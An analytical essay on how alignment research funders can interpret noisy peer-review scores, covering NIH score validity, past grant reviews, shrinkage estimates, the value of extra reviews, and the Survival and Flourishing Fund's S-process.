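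In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) called scores "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". It proposed that applicants and NIH staff no longer see exact scores, only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the second quarter or not discussed. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that even if scores may not separate close neighbours, they can still mark a real difference between the top of a list and the bottom. The R01 data support the society on one point, because the relationship between scores and citations was steepest among the best-scored grants. Hiding scores within the top quarter would therefore remove them where they were most informative.

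### What could count as a result in alignment research

Of the studies that Gallo and Glisson reviewed, 69 per cent used publications or citations to measure results, and only a quarter used more than one measure. Citations depend partly on the number of co-authors and the prestige of the journal, and positive results are cited more than negative ones. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, as Gallo and Glisson quote it, rejects tests based on citations altogether, partly because exaggerated or invalid findings are often cited more. In June 2026, NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* acknowledged that current measures of success rely heavily on publication and citation counts, and asked for alternatives based on replication, shared data and software, and training.

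Citations are probably a worse guide to the value of research in alignment than in medicine. Alignment researchers publish some of their work as forum posts or code, which citation databases may miss. An AI company can adopt a monitoring technique without citing anyone. A paper can also be cited often because it helps people build more capable models, which may do nothing for safety.

| Result | How a funder could check it | How it could mislead |
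|---|---|---|
| Use by AI developers | Ask developers two or three years later which methods they use | Companies may keep this secret, or use a method because it is cheap |
| Replicated findings | Pay another group to repeat the main experiment | A finding can be correct and unimportant |
| Later hires | Record where grantees work after three years | The grantee might have got the job without the grant |
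| Expert judgement years on | Ask experts to compare finished projects without seeing the original scores | The experts may share the original reviewers' mistakes |

None of these four measures shows whether AI systems will stay under human control, which is the purpose of the grants. That outcome may come too late to help a funder, and it will be the same for every grant, so it cannot show which ones helped. Expert judgement applies most widely, because it can cover a theorem, a piece of software or a training course. The judges should not have reviewed the original proposals, and the funder should include any rejected projects that went ahead with other money.

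Few alignment funders make enough grants to learn much from one round. Suppose a funder compared scores with later expert ratings for 33 grants, the number that grantmaking.ai made, and found a correlation of 0.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.58, so the scores might have no predictive value. With the Alignment Project's 60 grants, it would run from 0.05 to 0.51. Detecting a correlation as small as the one in the NIH data would take about 1,000 grants. Funders would have to pool their records to reach that number, so they would need to agree in advance on what to measure.

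### What reviews of past alignment grants found

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of the few public reviews of this kind. Nuño Sempere, an outside evaluator, looked at grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years earlier. He left out five because of a perceived conflict of interest and judged the other 23.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
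|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants had also succeeded, the figure would be 74 per cent. Those six received more than a third of the money, so the share of funding that went to successful grants is even less certain. Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a lack of public information did not always mean failure, because several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

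Sempere's two published examples show that such judgements can rest on evidence far from the final aim. Citations would not have helped to judge either grant. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, while noting that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The fund also gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, largely on the word of the centre's organiser.

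The review gives only a rough success rate for the grants the fund made. It covers no rejected applicants and does not compare outcomes with scores, so it cannot show whether the fund chose well. A success rate of about half might be a good sign if the fund was deliberately taking risks. Sempere noticed that grantees with experience of the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. A funder could test this on a larger set of grants.

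Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has tested more directly how well its staff predict grant results. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add forecasts such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and had marked 743 of them as true or false.

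Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50 per cent.

The staff were well calibrated overall, meaning events they thought 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time. The main exception was forecasts above 90 per cent, which came true only slightly more than half the time, although there were only eight of these. They were less good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto put this ability, called resolution, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which means the forecasts accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in what happened. He noted that staff made most forecasts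 in seconds or minutes.

That is far better than the 1 per cent for NIH scores, but whether a grantee will hire two people within nine months is easier to predict than whether its research will matter. The forecasts also covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and COVID-19 vaccines, so they are weak evidence about alignment in particular. In most cases, the person who made the forecast also decided whether it had come true. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, and they may differ from those that staff had scored. Even so, other funders could easily copy the method by having reviewers write down a specific forecast with each score and checking it later.

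### How AI-written applications change the signal

Most of the evidence above comes from proposals that people wrote without help from AI. Applications now take much less work to write. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), uses figures from 12 funders in six countries. It reports that applications rose by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Most of the growth came in the final year, when applications rose by about a third. The rise since 2022 ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. In the example round, a 57 per cent rise would increase the number of proposals from 100 to 157. With money for 20, the success rate would fall from 20 to 13 per cent.

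The quality of applications seems to have risen too. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), the share below the quality threshold fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025. The comparison starts four years before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not account for all of the change. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the figures, think AI played a significant part in the trends but say it is not yet possible to pinpoint how much.

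In July 2025, NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator and would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas (NIH, 2025). It had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The policy took effect that September and was still in force in June 2026, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

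The cap has not stopped the growth in applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the council meeting of May 2026, and more than 35,000 for January 2027 before the deadlines for small-business grants had passed. NIH had expected the cap to affect relatively few investigators, so the cap could do little about a rise in the number of people applying. To cope, most review panels now discuss 30 to 35 per cent of applications instead of about half. NIH does not say how much of the rise is due to AI.

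The best evidence on how AI affects the content of proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, which Qian, Wen and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. They examined about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities and 131,000 public awards, all submitted to or funded by NIH or the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract, and originality from how much its content differed from projects that the same agency had funded the year before. To keep differences in ability or style between researchers from distorting the result, they compared each researcher's proposals with one another.

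Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in originality of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. To check whether the drop only reflected style, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites scored almost the same on originality as the originals, which suggests that the ideas in the newer proposals, as well as the wording, had become more conventional.

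At NIH, higher AI use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5 per cent more publications from the resulting grants, but not with a clear increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, the team found no relationship between AI use and either funding or publications. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents these associations as causal in its headline. Qian and colleagues do not claim causation, since researchers may use AI more when writing up a safe, conventional project. Their funding results also rely on abstracts from only two universities, and their data end in 2025, so the study cannot show the effect of the newest AI agents.

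Rees and Wilsdon expect AI agents to make scores less informative. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees argues that when every proposal is well written, "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same", and reviewers struggle to tell excellent ideas from adequate ones. A simple calculation supports part of this. If the average score has a reliability of 0.6 and AI removes half the variance between proposals while the noise stays the same, reliability falls to 0.43.

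Whether scores would also become worse at predicting results depends on what polished writing used to indicate. If it was a sign of careful research, funders lose a useful clue when AI lets everyone write that way. If it mainly reflected fluent English or a university with a good grants office, reviewers might agree less but choose better. None of these studies measures whether scores predict results less well than they did before 2022, so the loss of signal is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. The same is true of Rees's warning that if AI both writes and reviews proposals, funders will end up measuring how well it imitates past winners.

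Rees and Wilsdon recommend giving more weight to researchers' track records, which are harder to fake. Sempere's observation about experienced grantees slightly supports this, but it would disadvantage newcomers, and alignment research needs many of them. Applicants would also find it harder to get through a short interview or produce a small pilot result with AI alone. An alignment funder can watch for the problem by calculating the reliability of its scores every round. If the variance between proposals shrinks from one round to the next while the noise stays the same, reviewers are finding the proposals harder to tell apart, whatever the cause.

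## Turning noisy scores into estimates of value

A funder that knows roughly how reliable its scores are can use them to estimate what each proposal is worth. In the simplest model, a score is the proposal's true value plus an error that averages zero across all proposals and doesn't depend on that value. The highest-scoring proposals tend to have positive errors, so their scores tend to overstate their value. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the average of all proposals, with noisier scores moved further.

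### How far to move a score

In the earlier four-proposal example, Proposal A had an average score of 8, and the average across all four proposals was 6.5. The estimated variance between proposals was 1, and the noise variance in an average of three reviews was 0.67. The funder could take A's score at face value, ignore it and assume A is average, or choose an estimate in between.

Suppose the funder keeps a fraction b of each proposal's distance from the average. Its estimates will then miss a share 1 − b of the real differences and let in a share b of the noise. The average squared error is

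(1 − b)² × 1 + b² × 0.67

Taking scores at face value (b = 1) gives an error of 0.67, and ignoring them (b = 0) gives an error of 1. The error is lowest, at 0.40, when b is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 0.6. That is the reliability of the average score, and the same algebra works for any two variances. The rule is therefore

estimated true score = overall average + reliability × (score − overall average)

For proposal A, this gives 6.5 + 0.6 × 1.5, or 7.4. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, no other estimate based on the scores has a smaller average squared error. Otherwise, this is still the best straight-line rule, but a curved one may do better.

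Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, objects that a method like this needs probability distributions the decision-maker may not have. A grant funder is in a better position than most because it can estimate the average and the reliability from its own round, though the shape of the distributions is harder to check.

### The example round

For the example round of 100 proposals, with three reviews each and money for 20, assume that a single review has a reliability of 0.30, in line with the studies of whole applicant pools. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three reviews a reliability of 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 0.56. The correlation between that average and true value is the square root of 0.56, or 0.75. Also assume that the average score is 6 out of 10 and that true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe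 a particular funder.

A proposal that scores 8 in this round has an estimated true score of 6 + 0.56 × 2, or 7.1. There is about a two in three chance that its true score lies between 6.5 and 7.8. The estimate depends only slightly on the reliability figure, and would be 6.9 if reliability were 0.45 and 7.3 if it were 0.65.

To compare grants with other uses of the money, the funder also needs a scale of value. If the average proposal is worth 1 and the standard deviation of true value is 0.5, the proposal that scored 8 is worth about 1.56. On this scale, about two proposals in 100 have negative value, which can happen in alignment if a project mainly helps people build more capable AI.

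| Place in the ranking | Average true value, in standard deviations above the mean | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.32 | 1.66 |
| 11–20 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| 21–30 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| 31–40 | 0.29 | 1.14 |

The top 20 proposals by score average 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, so the round produces 20 × 1.52, or about 30.5 units of value. With perfect knowledge, the funder would pick proposals averaging 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and get 34 units. Choosing at random would produce 20. Noisy as they are, the scores deliver three quarters of the improvement over random choice that perfect knowledge would. (These figures come from the bell curve for a very large pool. With exactly 100 proposals, the two averages for the top 20 are about 0.01 lower.)

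If the funder picked one proposal at random from places 11 to 20, just above the funding line, and another from places 21 to 30, just below it, the lower-ranked one would truly be better 38 to 39 per cent of the time. The higher-ranked group is still worth 0.14 more per grant on average, so a lottery that mixed the two groups would lose some value.

### Why winners disappoint

The 20 winners in the example have an average score of 7.9, but their average true score is 7.0. A funder that took the scores at face value would expect nearly 39 units of value from the round and get 30.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the people making the estimates are not optimistic.

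Their simplest case has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect 0.85 and get zero. With ten options, the average disappointment rises to 1.54.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation of three options with true values one standard deviation of error apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. The expected disappointment is 0.54, corrected from 0.22 in the original paper.

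In general, the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true value. This is because the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average, and the winner's true value can't be higher than the best option's. If errors sometimes change which option wins, the winning estimate is too high on average.

When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change which proposals a funder should pick. It moves every score the same fraction of the way to the average, so the top 20 still have the highest expected value. But shrinkage does affect how a funder should judge its past grants. If they did less well than their scores implied, the funder should expect some of that gap even if its reviewers were unbiased and its grantees worked hard.

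Shrinkage also affects any comparison with the quality bar. Suppose the funder in the example sets its bar at 1.5, which corresponds to a true score of 7. About 23 proposals will have an average score of 7 or more, so without shrinkage the funder will think it has more good proposals than it can fund. But a proposal needs an average score of about 7.8 for its estimated true score to reach 7, and only about nine will score that high. After funding those, the funder will have money left for 11 grants but no other proposals estimated to be above its bar.

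### When shrinkage changes the order

Reviewers drop out or miss deadlines, so some proposals get fewer reviews than others. Each proposal should therefore have its own reliability. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), a paper on testing changes to online products, gives the standard formula, which divides the variance of true values by the sum of that variance and the noise variance of the particular estimate. In the example round, reliability is 0.30 with one review, 0.46 with two and 0.56 with three.

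Suppose one proposal has a single review, a 9, and another has three reviews that average 8. The first proposal's estimated true score is 6 + 0.30 × 3, or 6.9, compared with 7.1 for the second. The first would need a 10 to rank higher. Among weak proposals, having fewer reviews helps. A single 3 gives an estimate of 5.1, while three reviews averaging 4 give 4.9.

Scores based on little evidence are therefore overrepresented at both ends of an unadjusted ranking. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 per cent, about four times as many as expected from their share of schools. In the example round, a cut-off at a score of 8 would admit about 14 per cent of proposals with one review but only 7 per cent of those with three. The proposals admitted on one review would also be worse, with an average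 true score of 6.9, compared with 7.5 for those admitted on three.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, illustrates the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19. The tenth is labelled 50, which is nearly exact. The highest label on the other nine is 60, so anyone who trusts the labels will choose a box of 45 coins over the one with about 50.

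Shrinkage solves this problem but can put proposals with fewer reviews at a disadvantage. If the funder in the example admits only proposals with an estimated true score of at least 7.1, it will accept about 7 per cent of those with three reviews and 2 per cent of those with one. That is the best use of the evidence it has, but applicants with one review lose out because the funder failed to get more. It would be fairer to get the missing reviews, at least for proposals that could still win.

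Differences between reviewers can also change the order. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) added a term for each assessor's strictness. They argued against ranking by estimated values alone, which leave out each estimate's uncertainty, and preferred the expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. Expected rank suits a funder that wants to know which proposals it can tell apart. Estimated value is the better guide for a funder that wants the most total value, because expected rank treats a proposal that is slightly better than its rivals the same as one that is ten times better.

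A funder should be careful about shrinking the scores of unconventional proposals more than others just because reviewers disagree about them. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences in value between proposals. If unconventional proposals have twice the noise variance of conventional ones but also twice the variance in true value, their scores are equally reliable and need the same shrinkage. Unwarranted extra shrinkage could add to the bias against innovative work described earlier.

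The estimate also depends on which average the funder shrinks scores towards. Suppose that theory proposals in a round average 5.5 and training programmes average 6.5. If the funder shrinks each kind towards its own average, a theory proposal that scores 8 gets an estimate of 6.9 and a training programme with the same score gets 7.3. This is more accurate if training programmes are better on average. If reviewers simply prefer them, the funder has counted the same prejudice twice, once in the score and once in the average. Separate averages are easier to defend when they come from the results of past grants rather than from scores.

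### When a few proposals are worth far more than the rest

Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve, but research results are often more unequal. Among the NIH grants described earlier, the standard deviation of citations was about twice the average, while the example assumes a standard deviation of value that is half the average. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

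The straight-line rule then shrinks ordinary leads too little and exceptional ones too much. As a crude illustration, suppose 90 proposals in the example round have a true score of 5.67 and ten have a true score of 9. The average is still 6, the standard deviation is still 1 and the reviews are as noisy as before, but the best estimates change.

| Average score from three reviews | Estimate if true scores follow a bell curve | Estimate if ten proposals are exceptional |
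|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

A score of 7 is now almost certainly an ordinary proposal with lucky reviews, and a score of 9 is almost certainly an exceptional one. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where a few changes produced much of the improvement. A fivefold increase in the cost of adopting a change raised the result needed to justify it by only half, because the strongest results needed little shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each experiment its own degree of shrinkage and reports less bias than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta. These companies can estimate the shape of the distribution from thousands of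 past experiments, but an alignment funder with 60 past grants can't, so it should treat any figure for the distribution's tails as a guess.

A scale from 1 to 10 can also hide heavy tails, since a proposal worth 50 times the average can't score more than 10. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, point out that review scales are arbitrary and that scores probably don't rise in proportion to the value of funding a proposal. If each extra standard deviation of true score in the example multiplied a proposal's value by 2.7 instead of adding 0.5, and the average proposal were still worth 1, places 1 to 10 would average 2.98 instead of 1.66. Places 11 to 20 would rise from 1.39 to 1.66, while places 21 to 30 would stay almost the same, at 1.26. Most of the extra value is at the top of the list, so the funder has more to lose by missing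 an outstanding proposal than by misjudging one near the funding line.

Errors can have heavy tails too, and this is more dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens to a goal as selection on an imperfect measure of it gets stronger. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the expected value of the goal keeps rising, even though the measure becomes less informative among the options that remain. In the example round, the correlation between score and true value similarly falls from 0.75 across all 100 proposals to about 0.47 among the 20 winners. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and the largest errors go with the worst options. In that case, stronger selection drives the goal towards its minimum.

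One mistaken reviewer usually can't distort an average of scores from 1 to 10 by much, because no score can be wrong by more than nine points. There is no such limit when funders estimate impact by multiplying several rough guesses. One guess that is 100 times too high can put a mediocre project at the top of the list, so funders should check the calculation behind any extraordinary estimate before acting on the ranking.

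### When reviewers share a mistake

The model assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers are all too optimistic about alignment research in general, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking does not change. Smith and Winkler show that such shared errors reduce the disappointment caused by selection, because they don't favor one option over another. But the funder will still overestimate the value of the whole round, and may spend money now that would do more good later.

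A shared preference for a fashionable method does more damage, because the reliability calculation counts it as a real difference in quality. Suppose a quarter of the apparent variance between proposals in the example comes from such preferences rather than from value. The right multiplier is then 0.42 instead of 0.56, and the proposal that scored 8 has an estimated true score of 6.8. The top 20 average 0.91 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.05. More reviews from the same group would reduce the noise but not this bias.

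A funder that has compared its scores with later results doesn't have to assume that reviewers' consensus equals value. It can estimate how many standard deviations a proposal's value lies above the mean by multiplying the proposal's score, also in standard deviations above the mean, by the correlation between scores and results. In the example, the correlation is 0.75 and the average winner scores 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the 1.05 used above. If the correlation were 0.09, as it was between scores and citations for NIH grants, the winners' value would average only 0.13 standard deviations above the mean. Each would be worth about 1.06, barely more than a proposal picked at random. The NIH figure probably understates how well scores predict value, because it covers only funded grants and measures only citations. The correlation for alignment grants could lie anywhere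 between 0.09 and 0.75, and the case for trusting the ranking is much stronger at the high end.

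## Deciding whether more review is worth its cost

Extra reviews make an average score more reliable, so a funder has to shrink it less toward the mean. But each additional review improves reliability less than the one before, and in a small field the best-qualified reviewers would often otherwise be doing the research.

### What each extra review adds

A single review in the example round has a reliability of 0.30. The Spearman–Brown formula, nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the average of five reviews a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68, and the square root of that is 0.83. The winners' average score is 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so their average true value is 0.83 × 1.40, or 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

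| Reviews per proposal | Reliability of the average | Winners' true value, in standard deviations above the mean | Value of the whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 32.6 |
| No limit | 1 | 1.40 | 34.0 |

One unit in the last column is the value of an average proposal. Going from one review per proposal to three takes 200 more reviews and adds 2.8 units, while going from three to five takes another 200 reviews and adds only 1.1.

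If the funder pays for reviews out of its grant budget, it can make fewer grants. When each proposal gets three reviews, a proposal right at the funding line is worth about 1.32 units, so the 1.1 units gained from the fourth and fifth reviews are worth about 80 per cent of one such grant. That gain takes 200 reviews, so the funder loses out if it pays more than 0.4 per cent of a grant for each. The second and third reviews are worth buying at up to about 1.1 per cent of a grant each.

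Whether another review is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on the size of the grants. A fourth or fifth review is worth at most $120 at grantmaking.ai's average grant of $30,000, and up to £1,800 at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. If a careful review takes three hours and an alignment researcher's time is worth $150 an hour, the review costs $450, which is more than it is worth to the first funder but well below the most it could be worth to the second.

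Some funders pay far less than this. The Foundation Dam, a Norwegian health charity, paid its reviewers 220 kroner per review in 2017 and 2018 (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*). Its average grant was 752,000 kroner, so each review cost about 0.03 per cent of that, less than a tenth of the break-even price in the example. The fee probably understates what the reviewers' time was worth, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the foundation could have bought more reviews.

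### Reviewing the close cases again

A review changes who wins only if it moves a proposal across the funding line. In the example round, two more reviews would have a 36 per cent chance of lifting the 25th-ranked proposal above the present line. The chance is about 3 per cent for the 50th-ranked proposal and practically zero for the 90th. A funder that buys two more reviews for each of the 100 proposals therefore wastes most of those reviews.

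Suppose instead that the funder accepts the top ten proposals outright, rejects the bottom 65 and buys three more reviews for each of the 25 in between. It then funds the ten of those 25 with the highest average score over all six reviews. The winners' true value averages 1.16, the same as with five reviews for every proposal, but this takes 75 extra reviews instead of 200. Each extra review is now worth up to 1.1 per cent of a grant, so a $450 review would pay for itself on grants of about $40,000 or more.

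The Foundation Dam used almost exactly this design. After three reviews of each proposal, it funded 12 per cent immediately, rejected 62 per cent and sent 25 per cent to three more reviewers.

Saving money in the first stage is riskier. If the funder in the example rejected the bottom 40 proposals after a single review of each, it would lose two or three of the 20 truly best. With three reviews each, it would lose fewer than one on average. A quick first reading is good value only if the funder sets a low threshold for passing it.

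### Errors that more reviews leave in place

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. In the earlier case, where a quarter of the apparent variance came from a shared taste for fashionable methods, going from three reviews to five would raise the winners' average only from 0.91 to 1.00. Even unlimited reviews from the same circle would raise it to just 1.21, compared with 1.40 without the bias. A fourth reviewer from a different background could therefore be more useful than one who thinks like the other three, even if the disagreement makes the scores look less reliable.

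Extra reviews are also worth less if scores predict results poorly. If the correlation between the average of three reviews and eventual value were 0.09, as it was for citations of NIH grants, the break-even price of a fourth or fifth review would fall from 0.4 to about 0.06 per cent of a grant, or from $400 to about $60 on a $100,000 grant. A funder that has never compared its scores with results doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth, so it might do better to spend the money on that comparison than on more reviews.

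### Training the reviewers

Training reviewers could make each review more reliable without adding more reviews. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or skip an 11-minute video about NIH's scoring scale, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The professors then read four one-line descriptions of proposals, taken from NIH's definitions, and chose the score that matched each. Those who watched the video got 74 per cent right, compared with 35 per cent for those who didn't. The reliability of their scores was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the other group.

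With only four descriptions, the reliability figures are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.71 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.96). The task also left out the hard part of reviewing, which is deciding how serious a proposal's weaknesses are, because each description already stated this. Sattler and colleagues call their results a probable best case. The more useful finding may be that experienced reviewers, who had sat on an average of 19 panels, knew the scale no better than beginners.

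The Foundation Dam trial tested feedback to reviewers of real proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues randomly assigned 42 reviewers to two groups. One group received a single page about the whole committee's scores in the previous round. Each reviewer in the other group received two reports comparing their own scores with the committee's, and the second arrived while they could still change their scores. The team then compared 2,398 pairs of reviews from before and after the feedback.

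On a scale from 1 to 10, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general page. The two reductions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This fits the later Norwegian finding that correcting for each reviewer's strictness removes very little disagreement. A reviewer who learns that their scores are low can raise them all and still disagree with other reviewers about which proposals are best.

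Across all the proposals, the reliability of three reviews rose from 0.33 to 0.43 between the two years. By the Spearman–Brown formula, getting the same improvement by adding reviewers would have taken about four and a half reviews per proposal. The trial can't show whether the feedback caused the improvement, because every reviewer received a report of some kind and most had gained a year's experience. Sending the reports is reasonable, since a spreadsheet can produce them and most reviewers who answered the survey wanted them again, but a funder shouldn't cut the number of reviews because it expects the reports to make them more reliable.

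### How the S-process uses disagreement

Averaging reviewers' scores treats their disagreement as noise to remove. The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to distribute most of its money, instead lets each evaluator act on their own judgment.

1. For each project, every evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the project gets more money.
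2. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue and adjust their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money it wants to allocate on each one's advice.
4. An algorithm takes turns between the evaluators, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes. At each turn, it assigns a little of one evaluator's budget to the project where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the project has already received.
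5. The funder looks at the results and can make final changes.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are evaluating four projects, and the funder gives each evaluator $100,000 to allocate. Each project can use up to $100,000. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar given to each project would do, up to that limit.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
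| Model tests | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Training course | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Theory of shutdown | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the money is allocated $50,000 at a time, Ana's first $50,000 goes to the theory project, Ben's to the monitoring tool and Carla's to the model tests. Their second $50,000 goes to the same projects and uses up the money. A funder that ranked the projects by average would have chosen the training course and rejected the theory project, which two of the three evaluators think is nearly worthless. The funder can still overrule Ana by giving her a smaller budget. With $50,000, she could fund only half of the theory project.

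Ana can't get more money for her favourites by doubling all her numbers, because the numbers only determine the order in which she spends her own budget. She might gain by understating her interest in the monitoring tool and leaving Ben and Carla to pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the process to some extent, but not without making it obvious.

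The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists likely cases of championing. The round had 12 evaluators in three groups and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's curves. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, received $200,000 on the advice of one group and nothing from the other two groups or the simulated evaluator. FAR AI, a research organisation, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated evaluator. These figures don't prove that an average would have rejected AI Safety Camp, because the simulated evaluator accounted for only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million and may have given nothing to projects that others had already funded.

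Following champions loses value if their enthusiasm is mostly luck. Suppose the funder in the example round ignored the averages and chose the 20 proposals with the highest single score from any of their three reviewers. If all disagreement were noise, the winners would average 0.90 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.05, and the round would lose 1.5 of its 30.5 units, a fairly small loss. Champions would make up for it if they sometimes knew something important that the other reviewers didn't. They are more likely to do so when the reviewers come from different fields and when a few projects are worth far more than the rest.

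### The strain on the 2026 round

The S-process needs evaluators to have time to form their own views, and in 2026 they had too little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund received about 200 proposals that qualified for evaluation, up from about 120 in 2025, but still asked each evaluator for a nominal 30 hours. An evaluator who divided that time equally would have had about nine minutes per proposal, down from 15.

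One evaluator published a criticism, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the funders decided. The fund had asked evaluators to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The evaluator thought they had read no application in full, and reported that colleagues often worked from AI summaries. If several evaluators rely on the same faulty summary, averaging their views won't remove its error.

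The post also describes curves that did not reflect what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with funding beyond $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after a colleague objected. An evaluator from the round replied that they might be the person described and that the figures had made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism as a whole. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision. Even so, the critic guessed that the fund's choices achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money.

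The organisers replied that evaluators had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, the same number as the year before. That would leave about 35 minutes for each of the 50. They added that evaluators had divided the proposals among themselves, and that a software fault that blocked skimming had affected three proposals and lasted less than a day. Applicants in a hurry could get "speculation grants" from individuals with their own budgets, who had approved more than $8 million in April and May. The organisers defended the long application form by saying that a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals.

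Their reply addresses some of the complaints about procedure, but not the one about time. Mowshowitz, who is more positive about the fund overall, agreed with the specific criticisms. He has always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that, and wrote that nobody could keep 200 applications in their head.

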